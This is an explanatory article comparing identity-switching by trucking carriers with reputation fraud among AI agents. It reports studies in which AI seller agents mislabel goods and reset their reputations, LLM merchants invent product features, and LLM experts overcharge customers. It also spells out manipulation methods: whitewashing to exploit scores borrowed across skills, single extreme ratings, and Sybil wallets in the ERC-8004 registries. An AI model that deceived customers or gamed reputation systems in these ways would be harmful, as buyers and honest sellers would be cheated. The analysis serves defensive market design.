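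FMCSA has since tried to make new numbers harder to get. Since April 7, 2025, new applicants have had to scan an identity document and their face. In the first seven weeks, 20,051 people passed and 3,195, or nearly 14 percent, failed or did not finish, according to agency figures in Overdrive's *FMCSA's facial recognition tech actually stopping fraudsters?* Data from the company CarrierOK, in FreightWaves' *FMCSA crackdown on carrier fraud halves newly published authorities*, indicate a larger effect. The share of applications that advanced to publication, an intermediate step before approval, fell from 60–65 percent to about 30 percent in April.

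Neither figure separates cheats from honest people who had trouble with the scan or gave up. The check confirms that an applicant is the person on the document, but the contractor that runs it sends FMCSA only that confirmation and no personal data. The agency therefore can't tell from the scan alone whether the same person was behind a banned company. A banned owner's cousin with a valid license would also pass.

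On May 19, 2026, FMCSA replaced its old registration software with Motus, which keeps the face scans and adds outside checks that each business is real. The Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) estimates that several thousand suspicious numbers belong to fraudulent companies, and promises that Motus will stop companies from cycling through numbers. The records Motus inherited are in poor condition. When FMCSA wrote to 2.2 million registered users, 18 percent of the letters came back undeliverable, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Unveils Motus to Modernize Carrier Registration*, though many of those businesses may simply have closed.

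FMCSA also checks changes to existing records, because a dishonest operator could take over an old number instead of applying for a new one. When a company updates its details, the agency checks the officer's signature against the people authorized on the form, according to a Department of Transportation letter to Senator Chuck Grassley.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general referred 20 trucking and bus cases of all kinds for criminal or civil prosecution between April and September 2026 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*). Neither that count nor the figures on identity checks show whether fewer banned owners are back on the road or crashes have fallen. A bill before Congress, the SAFE Act, would require FMCSA to study chameleon carriers and test an automated tool for detecting them.

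Legitimate companies have had trouble with Motus. On launch day some could not claim their existing numbers, and others struggled with the identity check, according to Land Line's *FMCSA launches Motus; carriers run into early snags*. The law firm Benesch wrote in *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026) that some active companies' status had become uncertain in the new system, which worried customers who check it before handing over freight. The firm advised companies to warn customers early. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reported that by September FMCSA had stopped penalizing companies for late record updates while it stabilized the software, and that the agency had warned about fake websites that imitate Motus.

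### Trucks leave traces that wallets need not

Trucking companies change identities even though it is illegal and they need expensive equipment to stay in business. Some owners of AI agents will very likely do the same in registries where a new identity is legal and costs a few cents. Some cheats will probably also go to whichever registry, or part of a registry, checks least, as the movers did when they switched to freight applications.

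These numbers don't apply to agents. The flagged share of 1.7 percent reflects what trucking companies stood to lose from fines and shutdown orders, and an agent that loses little business from bad ratings has less reason to discard its record. Agents could also create thousands of identities in an afternoon, which a trucking company can't do.

GAO's method works because an owner who wants to keep the business usually keeps some of its trucks, phone numbers, premises or people. The owner of an AI agent can move the same software to a new wallet without carrying over any detail that a registry records. Investigators can sometimes link wallets by who funded them, but a careful owner can avoid creating that link. The software is not a reliable way to identify the owner, since thousands of unrelated owners may run the same model, much as unrelated truckers choose the same company name.

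Scanning the faces of agents' owners would stop them from re-registering to escape a bad record only if the registry also linked each owner to their earlier agents. FMCSA's face scan in 2025 did not link people to their earlier trucking companies.

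## AI sellers and service agents that cheat: three experiments

GAO could only estimate how many trucking companies had returned under new names, because it couldn't see who really ran them. In a simulated market, researchers know the quality of every product and can count every false claim. Three 2026 studies use this advantage to examine AI sellers that mislabel goods, a principal that replaces identities whose reputations are damaged, and agents that earn trust in one skill and use it in another.

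### A market where mislabeling pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, which includes the multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier, describes a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A seller can make a high-quality product for $4 or a low-quality one for $2, and can advertise either as high or low quality. Products advertised as high quality sell for $8, and those advertised as low quality sell for $3. Buyers discover the true quality only after paying, and then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

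| Product | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

A seller can spend $18 on production each round, enough for four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. Four high-quality products sold honestly earn $16, while nine low-quality ones advertised as high-quality earn $54. Bad ratings didn't reduce sales, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so. The sellers couldn't have known that in advance. According to their instructions, a higher rating might attract more buyers, profit was their only objective, and they could advertise any quality they liked.

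A seller that understood this market and cared only about money would have mislabeled every product from the first round. In five runs with ratings alone, the sellers mislabeled an average of 45.8 of the 357 products sold, or 13 percent. The average seller made $12.34 a round, less than it would have earned by honestly selling four good products. GPT-4o cheated much less than would have been profitable, but it was also poor at making money honestly, so it may not have been holding back on purpose.

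### Stated plans and actual resets

The researchers also interviewed each seller in every round and kept the answers out of the seller's memory. Each question described a weakness in the rating system and offered two answers, one of which exploited that weakness.

| Situation in the question | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
| The market closes after this round | 100% |
| A reset would clear many bad reviews | 63.4% |
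| Buyers have no history to check yet | 43.4% |
| Price cuts would build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Feedback reaches buyers late | 16.2% |

In the first question, each seller was asked to imagine that its reputation was about to be deleted, and every seller in all five runs chose to sell low quality. This is close to the only answer consistent with instructions to maximize profit, and it shows that GPT-4o understood the incentive. The sellers' written reasoning during the actual market is somewhat better evidence of a plan, because they mentioned deception rarely in the early rounds and much more often in the last three.

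The reset question told the seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whatever its real record was. It then offered a reset as the first option, so the 63.4 percent is how often the model accepted the suggestion. (The question about price cuts has its own problem, since sellers in this market can't set prices.)

The paper's appendix also counts the resets that sellers carried out. From a certain round on, sellers could choose to reset their reputation, and they did so 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. They apparently gave up a round's sales each time, because the rules allowed only one action per round. But the reset was again a listed option, and the count doesn't show whether the sellers who used it had bad ratings. A clean record also brought them no extra customers, so some of the resets may have been mistakes.

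### Adding a deposit

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which the paper calls a truth warrant. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would collect the deposit if the claim was false. An honest seller got the deposit back.

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller who posts a deposit and mislabels a product earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when p exceeds 1/4. Challenging is worthwhile for a buyer who thinks the claim has more than a 1/8 chance of being false, because the expected payout then exceeds the $1 fee (1/8 × $8). The oracle problem does not arise because the simulation settles every challenge using the product's true quality.

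| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Mislabeled products sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality products sold | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The fall in mislabeling is too large for variation between runs to easily explain. But the deposits probably didn't work by making cheating unprofitable. Deposits were optional and buyers bought everything, so a seller could skip the deposit, mislabel a product and still earn $6.

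The totals are also consistent with nobody losing a deposit. The honest high-quality sales at $4 each, 83 honest low-quality sales at $1 each and 14 mislabeled sales at the full $6 each add up to $1,625 without subtracting any penalties. Unless the totals exclude penalties, the mislabeled products either had no deposit or went unchallenged.

The sellers may have responded to the new instructions, which explained how honest sellers keep their profits and dishonest ones are caught. They also spent about 92 percent of their production budgets instead of 64 percent. The deposit rules didn't require this extra spending, which accounts for most of the rise in profit.

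Cheating also varied a lot between markets with the same formal rules. In the runs used for the interviews, sellers listed 131.6 mislabeled products on average, nearly three times as many as in the ratings-only runs above. In another test, the researchers let sellers message each other and posted news of financial trouble in their channel. Mislabeling in the ratings-only market then dropped below ten products per run, a larger drop than the deposits had produced.

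In that test, deposits lowered the number of mislabeled products from 7.4 to 0 when the news was about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was about a large loan payment due in a week. When the news was about competitors cutting prices, the number fell from 9.8 to 8.0, well within the variation between runs. The paper suggests that deposits work less well when profit margins shrink. But prices and margins in the simulation never changed, so the sellers were reacting only to the text.

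In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) found that deposits on advertising claims limited deception in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales. This makes it less likely that the result with GPT-4o is peculiar to that model.

### Used cars sold under replaceable names

Karten and colleagues, who simulated the price war described earlier, also built a used-car market in which twelve sellers offer cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal runs K of the sellers. It has only poor cars, each worth $5,000, and advertises them as better ones. A buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. The principal's sellers write in different styles, such as formal, casual or technical, so that their advertisements don't look related.

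Each round, a buyer sees five randomly chosen listings and can buy one car. The buyer can't see the sellers' names, but in the main tests can see each seller's reputation, the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the principal's identities drops below 0.3, the principal retires that identity and opens another with a reputation of 0.8.

This replacement rule is part of the simulation's code, so the experiment tests how well AI buyers cope with a principal that always whitewashes. It can't show whether an AI seller would whitewash, because no model generated the idea or chose when to do it.

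The starting score of 0.8 also spares newcomers from having to build a reputation first. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, so a new identity looked only slightly worse than an established one. By contrast, new identities in the *Tempting the Agent* simulations started at 0.01. If the 0.8 stands for eight good votes out of ten, each new identity can collect at least six bad reviews before the principal has to replace it.

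| | K = 3 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers run by the dishonest principal | 25% | 75% |
| Its share of all revenue | Under 5% | 10–17% |
| Cars sold per round | About 10 | About 6 |

The buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4, with three runs per setting, and all the sellers ran on Gemini. Buyers choosing at random would have given the principal roughly 25 and 75 percent of sales, so all three models avoided most of the fraud without special instructions. The Claude and GPT buyers avoided less of it than the Gemini buyers.

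Karten and colleagues point out that the buyers could have done better. The dishonest identities' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, far below those of honest sellers, but the buyers didn't use this gap consistently. A newly opened identity would have been harder to spot.

Trade fell by 40 percent, which Karten and colleagues attribute to buyers passing on suspicious listings. If buyers become too suspicious to buy good cars, the drop harms honest sellers too. But the number of honest sellers also fell, from nine to three, which suggests that a shortage of good cars could account for much of the decline.

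### Teaching buyers to be skeptical

One remedy was a longer prompt for buyers. It included typical prices for each quality of car and a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars. Its instructions were to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases, and to wait if nothing looked like good value.

With Gemini buyers and six dishonest identities, this prompt lowered the principal's share of revenue by about 30 percent, and trade stayed roughly the same. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Buyers can use the price list to spot a car priced too high for its description, but a poor car described as mint and priced at $45,000 would pass that check. To reject it, a buyer has to rely on the seller's reputation or on having been cheated in a similar way before.

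The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. They rewarded it for detecting fraud, buying good-value cars and keeping the market healthy, and added more dishonest identities as it improved. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent, and it bought from dishonest sellers 11 percent of the time.

The gain of four points is small compared with the variation during training, when the rate moved between 87 and 95 percent. The result is still useful because the buyer kept up this rate as the average number of dishonest identities rose from three to about seven. The buyer also continued to buy from honest sellers, at a rate that varied between 17 and 33 percent, so it wasn't avoiding fraud by never buying anything. The trained model was only one of the twelve buyers in each training market, and the dishonest sellers didn't learn in response, whereas real ones would.

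### A good score in the wrong skill

The used-car dealer needs new names, but an agent can also win undeserved trust under a single name, even when all its ratings are true. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examines this problem on platforms that keep a separate score for each skill.

Separate scores for each app can help match tasks to agents. Xia and Wang examined published results for 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving phone, payment, music and other apps. The best agent overall succeeded at 48.8 percent of the tasks. Sending each task to the best agent for the app involved would have raised the success rate to 54.2 percent.

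Many agents will have done only a few tasks in any one skill, so their scores there are unreliable. A platform can supplement them with results from related skills:

estimated score = sum of (weight × number of tasks × average result) ÷ sum of (weight × number of tasks)

In each sum, the skill itself has a weight of 1 and related skills have a smaller weight, which Xia and Wang set to 0.1. Ten note-taking tasks therefore count as much as one phone task in an agent's phone score. In their simulation of very different agents with one task per skill, borrowing from related skills reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40 percent.

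The table applies the formula to agents with invented records, where 1 is a perfect result:

| Agent | Note-taking tasks | Phone tasks | Estimated phone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced honest agent | 24, average 0.80 | 24, average 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Newcomer | 1, result 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| Busy note-taker | 24, average 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| Note-taker that failed one phone task | 24, average 1.00 | 1, result 0 | 0.71 |

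The newcomer gets the highest possible phone score after a single note-taking task. For an agent with no phone tasks, the formula reduces to

(0.1 × B × s) ÷ (0.1 × B) = s

where B is the number of note-taking tasks and s their average result. Both B and the weight cancel out. Borrowed results are supposed to count for little, but that only works when there are direct results to outweigh them. An agent with none is judged entirely on its notes, just as the weather service in the opening example could be hired as a translator.

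The formula also rewards whitewashing. An agent that has failed many phone tasks can raise its phone score by returning under a new name, doing one note-taking task well and avoiding phone tasks until the platform sends it one.

Xia and Wang tested the attack without using any AI models. They added an invented agent to the AppWorld records and gave it perfect results in note-taking and none in phone tasks. The platform then sent phone tasks to the invented agent, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means replacing a perfect agent with a useless one. This appears to be the loss on phone tasks alone, since capturing one of seven skills couldn't raise the average loss across all seven that far.

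The attack also skewed the test that Xia and Wang propose for deciding whether separate scores are worthwhile. For note-taking and phone tasks, the estimated benefit fell from 0.19 to −0.06 when the attacker's results counted toward the overall score. A platform that relied on this test might abandon separate scores that were useful.

### Limiting what a score can borrow

Most of the defenses that Xia and Wang considered had no effect on the attack:

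| Defense | Loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many note-taking tasks count | 0.94 | One is enough |
| Cap the borrowed contribution | 0.94 | There are no direct results to outweigh it |
| Borrow only between skills with correlated results | 0.94 | Honest agents' scores in the two skills are closely correlated |
| Flag agents with perfect notes and no phone tasks | 0.94 | Finds the attacker but doesn't stop it |
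| Borrow only after at least one phone task | 0 | The attacker has none |

An attacker can get around the last defense by deliberately failing a phone task. Direct evidence then counts against the attacker, which needed 64 note-taking tasks to win phone work again after one failure. After two or more failures, 64 weren't enough. Xia and Wang describe this requirement as steep, but by their formula it grows only in proportion to the number of failures. An attacker needs just one failure to pass the check, so the attack takes about 65 tasks, which may be little work for software.

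The formula seems to allow an even easier way around it. An agent whose only phone task succeeds gets a phone score of 1.00. If it has a one in five chance of success and new identities are free, it needs about five identities on average to get one with a perfect score. Requiring ten phone tasks instead of one would make this much harder, but honest newcomers would also have to find ten customers willing to hire them without a score.

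Another remedy, which Xia and Wang didn't test, is to start every agent's record with a few imaginary average results. Adding two phone tasks scored at 0.5 to every record would lower the newcomer's score from 1.00 to 0.52. The number of note-taking tasks would affect the score again, and a limit on them would start to work.

All of this assumes that a program can check whether an agent completed its task. Xia and Wang exclude services such as translation and writing, where the only evidence is often a customer's opinion and an attacker could also fake the ratings.

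### Cheating without a script

No agent in these three experiments invented its own scheme. TruthMarketTwin gave its agents mislabeling and resets as options, Karten and colleagues programmed the fraud, and Xia and Wang wrote the attacker's record. The used-car market is better evidence that models are able to deceive, since a model wrote the misleading advertisements and some AI buyers fell for them. But producing a misleading score across skills takes no special ability.

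An experiment on product listings comes closer to measuring inclination. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, gave AI merchants partial information about real products and had them write listings. The merchants ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were told to be honest but were also under pressure to outsell their rivals, and 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false.

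No one gave these merchants a list of false claims to choose from, though the prompts pushed them to win. They rarely invented features when their products differed from competitors' products. Some of the inventions may have been guesses about missing details rather than attempts to deceive, and all four models are well behind the strongest ones now available.

Yang and colleagues then designed a reputation penalty that uses only customers' complaints:

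penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075), or zero if the complaint rate is below 7.5 percent

Here r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and c sets the overall severity. The threshold allows for mistaken complaints, which honest sellers also receive. The penalty per complaint rises with reputation because the researchers assume that customers question well-regarded sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 percent under the other penalties tested.

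Losing reputation and sales had almost no effect on how often the merchants invented features. The penalty worked only when the researchers also added an instruction to the merchant's prompt, after its score fell, to reconsider whatever it had recently changed. When the merchant kept this lesson in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most features, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Explaining the penalty in advance made the merchants write about correcting themselves, but they still invented features about half the time.

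A penalty can therefore protect customers by sending them elsewhere, even if the agent learns nothing from it. Making the agent more honest is harder for a platform, because the note has to go into a prompt that the agent's owner controls.

### Customers who look only at the price

The AI buyers in that study saw two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. They chose the one with invented features in at least 80 percent of cases, and usually far more. The test's design partly explains this, since a buyer who can't check the claims would reasonably prefer the product with more features.

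*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests customers more strictly, in a simulation with four experts and four customers that all run on GPT-5.1. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem but can't tell which. The expensive treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who stays home instead receives $1.60.

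A dishonest expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The customer then has a 50 percent chance of receiving $10, and does better by not visiting an expert if the price is above $3.40. Over 16 rounds, experts told to maximize their own payoff cheated almost every time, as did experts given no objective. Competition lowered the price of the expensive treatment to between $4 and $6, still above $3.40, but nearly all the customers kept visiting.

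In half of the simulated markets, customers could recognize each expert from one round to the next and avoid those who had cheated them:

| Experts' instruction | Customers' total income, experts recognizable | Not recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | $55 | $160 |
| No stated objective | $184 | $103 |

The four customers would have received $102 in total if they had stayed home. Being able to recognize experts left them worse off in one case and better off in the other, so reputation did not reliably protect them. They responded mainly to prices and didn't work out the experts' incentives.

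This is consistent with the used-car buyers' better results, because those buyers could see ratings from everyone, while Erlei and Meub's customers had only their own experience. A customer whose problem went unsolved knew something was wrong but had no honest expert to switch to, because all the experts were cheating. The experts also knew the market would end after 16 rounds, which in theory removes the value of a good reputation from the start.

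Changing the experts' instructions had a much larger effect than letting customers recognize the experts. Experts told to care only about fairness, or to maximize the combined payoff of expert and customer, rarely left a big problem unsolved. But the four experts told to maximize the combined payoff charged so little that together they lost about $60, so their owners would have little reason to keep that instruction.

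## Fake feedback in the ERC-8004 agent registries

The sellers in those experiments were simulated, but real AI agents already have public reputation records. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and rating them, with no company in charge. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis presented it in *ERC-8004* (2025) as a way for agents with different owners to find and trust each other. Its contracts have run on Ethereum since January 29, 2026, although the standard is still officially a draft.

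### From registration to a rating

The standard has three registries, and each blockchain has its own copies. The identity registry lists agents, and the reputation registry stores ratings of them. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and loses a deposit for reporting the wrong result. It had not launched on Ethereum, BNB Chain or Base by May 2026, so customers there had only the ratings to go on. (Base is a blockchain launched by the exchange Coinbase.)

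When someone registers a translation agent on Base, the identity registry creates a token with a new number and puts it in the owner's wallet. The token links to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services. The owner can also name a wallet for payments.

A customer finds the file, sends the agent a manual to translate and pays. Many agents take payment through x402, a protocol in which a website responds to a request with a price and the customer's software resends the request with a signed payment. Neither the payment nor the translation passes through the registries.

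The customer then posts a rating, which consists of the agent's number, a value and up to two tags, such as "quality". The customer can add a link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. The customer can later mark the rating as revoked, but nobody can delete it.

The registry keeps no overall score. Instead, a program sends it a list of reviewers, and optionally a tag, and the registry returns the plain average of their ratings.

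The contract rejects a rating if it comes from the wallet that owns the agent or from one that wallet has authorized as an operator. It checks nothing else about who is rating, so the owner can create a second wallet for free, send it a few cents for fees and post a perfect rating from there. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, lists the rejection of self-feedback among common errors and advises developers to "Connect a different wallet."

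An early ERC-8004 draft on Ethereum's standards site required agents to sign a permission for each client who wanted to rate them, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use require neither. The permission rule would have kept strangers from posting bad ratings, but it would not have stopped self-promotion, because an owner could have given permission to its own second wallet.

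### Who has registered

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
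| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

That makes 173,473 agents in all, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 by October 2026. The second row counts any service that an agent's file declares, whether or not it works, although the paper's abstract describes these services as live. The share of working agents could be higher than the table suggests, because some agents whose files failed the validity test may still work. The test requires one field to match the standard's wording exactly, and a quarter of agents on Base had a file that failed it.

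Many registrations are copies. The same description, of a trading agent that works on several blockchains, appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Chain. Ownership on BNB Chain looks very equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.13 compared with 0.73 on Ethereum, because most wallets there hold only one or a few agents. This means either that one product has tens of thousands of users or that someone controls tens of thousands of wallets.

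OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, analyzed Ethereum separately up to June 9, 2026 and found that 95 percent of agents had never received a review and that registered agents rarely rated each other. A reader replied that agents may do most of their business off the blockchain, in which case the registry would omit much of the trust that exists. That is possible, but customers could not learn about that trust from the registry.

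### Numbers that don't mean the same thing

The contract accepts any value up to 10³⁸ in either direction, and reviewers can write whatever they like as a tag. They have used the same field for very different things:

| Tag | Blockchain | Median value | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Chain | 70 | Rating out of 100 |
| health-check | Ethereum | 4 | Rating out of 5 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 1 | Yes |
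| trade | Base | 0 | No |
| revenues | Base | 1,661.50 | Money earned |

An agent with a quality rating of 100 and a "yes" recorded as 1 averages 50.5, although both are the highest possible ratings. Averaging only the ratings with one tag helps only partly, because reviewers also disagree about what a tag means. On Ethereum, some ratings tagged "review" are out of 5 and others are out of 100.

If average ratings measured quality, an agent registered on two blockchains should tend to do well on both or badly on both. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Chain and Base, and the rank correlation between their two scores was 0.05, close to zero. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Chain, which left little variation to correlate but also gave customers little help in choosing between agents.

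### Moving an average with one rating

Because values have almost no limit, one reviewer can set an agent's average to any number. If an agent has n ratings, the reviewer posts

needed rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. An attacker could lower that average to zero by posting a single rating of about −155,000 (1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9). On Base, the median fee for posting a rating is $0.0027, and an extreme value costs no more than an ordinary one. A single rating can also raise an average. An agent with nine ratings averaging 40 can reach 90 with one rating of 540.

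The attack succeeds only if whoever calculates the average includes the attacker's rating. The registry's averaging function requires a list of reviewers, but a careless developer can fetch the list of all reviewers and pass it to the function. Quicknode's website ignores values outside 0 to 100, so this attack wouldn't affect the scores it shows.

There is also little sign that anyone has tried it. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, but 730 of them were revenue figures. Only 20 values were below zero.

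The early draft's limit of 0 to 100 would have prevented the attack in this form. An attacker would then need more ratings to have the same effect. Using the median, the middle rating when all are in order, would require roughly as many fake ratings as honest ones. The table gives the number of fake ratings that would push an agent below 90 if all its honest ratings were 99.9, with the cost at Base's median fee:

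| Method of scoring | Agent with 4 ratings | Agent with 1,552 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of any values | 1 (0.3 cents) | 1 (0.3 cents) |
| Average of values from 0 to 100 | 1 (0.3 cents) | 171 (46 cents) |
| Median | 4 (1.1 cents) | 1,552 ($4.19) |

Both changes help the most popular agents, though even for them the attack costs less than $5. They do very little for a typical agent, since rated agents on Base have about four ratings each. Limiting values also doesn't fix the problem of mixed scales, because a "yes" recorded as 1 is still within the range.

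An attacker can submit many ratings from a single wallet. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting each reviewer once would stop that, but the attacker could then spread the ratings over new wallets.

### Reviewers without receipts

Very few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer was a customer. Xiong and colleagues searched the files attached to ratings for a payment reference or a record of a task. They found neither for 98.7 percent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and 100 percent on BNB Chain.

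Because customers might have paid without saying so, the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. This doesn't prove that the other 93.8 percent were fake, since a real customer could have paid by ordinary transfer, paid from another wallet or used a free service.

On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41 percent, had no registration file. These agents received ratings even though a customer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

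### Following the money to a common owner

To find reviewers with the same owner, Xiong and colleagues checked where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee for a rating, and the ledger shows who sent it. The researchers grouped reviewers together if their first money came from the same address or if one had funded another. They treated an address that funded reviewers on two blockchains as a single funder. They flagged the members of these groups as likely Sybil identities.

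They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated every score:

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the score, where others remained | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

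Some reviewers behaved much like automated programs. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Chain, 20 wallets with one funder posted 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. On Ethereum, a group of nine wallets posted 90 ratings of three agents, and nearly nine in ten of those ratings were 100.

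### Strangers with the same funder

Wallets with the same first funder don't necessarily have the same owner. Exchanges often pay withdrawals from a few ordinary wallets, so if two strangers withdraw money from the same exchange into new wallets, those wallets can have the same first funder. A service that gives new users a few cents for fees would also link their wallets this way.

Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but they don't describe excluding ordinary wallets that belong to exchanges or onboarding services, so their method could link strangers who used the same service. If an exchange uses one address on several blockchains, the rule for combining them would link even more strangers. The method also misses some coordinated reviewers, such as the 80 wallets on Base, whose operator paid through a contract. The researchers connected these wallets only by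 tracing the payments separately.

On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 ratings that cited a payment (92.6 percent), the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that citing a payment does not help distinguish genuine ratings from fake ones, because reviewers can enter any reference they like.

But they traced 669 of the references, and 668 led to real payments into the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow account. Since only 57 of the 770 ratings came from unflagged reviewers, at least 611 ratings from flagged reviewers cite a real payment. Some of these reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied a reference from the public ledger. Others may be real customers whose wallets got their first money from the same service.

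A comparison group would help settle this. Researchers could take the same number of wallets that had never rated an agent and count how many shared a first funder, much as GAO checked how often trucking companies with nothing to hide matched a new applicant. They could also remove known exchange addresses and see how far the percentages fell.

The 59.2 percent figure for BNB Chain represents only 45 of 76 reviewer wallets, and the group of 20 wrote about three-quarters of all the ratings there. A shared exchange would not explain why those 20 wallets posted thousands of similar ratings, so the evidence for large-scale coordination is strong even though the exact shares are uncertain.

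Coordinated feedback is also not necessarily fraudulent. Many tags on Base concern risk and trust scores, and a monitoring service could publish such scores from many wallets without being paid to flatter an agent. Its ratings would still appear to come from many independent reviewers.

### When fake ratings lower a score

Flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum, especially for the agents that customers were most likely to hire. Among those with a valid file and a declared service, the median increase was 15.9 points. Flagged ratings usually lowered scores on BNB Chain. On Base, they lowered scores by 5.2 points on average, but the median change was close to zero.

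Mixed scales are a simpler explanation than competitors sabotaging each other, though sabotage is possible. In the BNB Chain group of 20 wallets, 73 percent of the scores were exactly 70. A 70 lowers the average of an agent that other reviewers rated 95, even if the reviewer meant it as a good score. On Base, a 0 that means "no" lowers the average much more. These comparisons also cover only agents that kept some ratings, which on BNB Chain means 154 of the 4,310 rated agents.

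### What an attack could earn

Xiong and colleagues calculate that one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent's score above 90. A rating on Base costs $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times as much. They take this as evidence that manipulation costs far less than the value it controls.

However, the 70 cents is all the money the agent was known to have received, including money from honest work, so it doesn't measure what a cheat would gain from one fake rating. The study also doesn't show that customers look at these scores before they pay. On the other hand, the 70 cents leaves out payments made through escrow or to wallets shared by several agents, so some agents earned more than the data show.

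Because nobody punishes fake ratings, one would pay for itself if it raised the median agent's income by just 0.4 percent. At the median fee, posting all 122,798 ratings on Base would have cost about $330, so one person could have paid for most of them as an experiment. Some reviewers may have hoped to earn rewards for being active. On BNB Chain, 83 percent of the web services that the researchers could classify were about earning rewards or completing tasks to get them.

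The study doesn't check for whitewashing, in which the owner of a badly rated agent registers a new one. Researchers could use the ledger to look for it among owners who reuse a wallet or a funder. But the owner of an agent that earns 70 cents has little reason to replace it.

### Buying a record

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the registry records ratings under the token's number. When the token is transferred, the registry clears the payment wallet but keeps the ratings. Someone who has never translated anything can therefore buy the identity of a translator with 300 good reviews.

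Steven Tadelis uses models of trade in business names to explain who would want to buy one. In his first model, customers can't see that a business has changed hands. A skilled owner values a good name because good work will keep it good, but can also build one from nothing. An unskilled owner will probably spoil a good name eventually, but is less likely to build one, so buying one is attractive.

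A good name that can be bought can never guarantee a skilled owner. If only skilled owners bought good names, customers would pay a high price to anyone who had one, and unskilled owners would then want to buy one too.

In his later model, owners who are about to leave the market have a reason to behave well, because cheating lowers the price they can get for their identity. An owner who could steal $50 or sell a clean identity for $80 does better by staying honest if the theft would cut that price by more than $50.

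This works only if buyers of the identity learn about the theft before they pay. They probably won't if customers take weeks to discover bad work or if the seller can hide a complaint among fake positive reviews.

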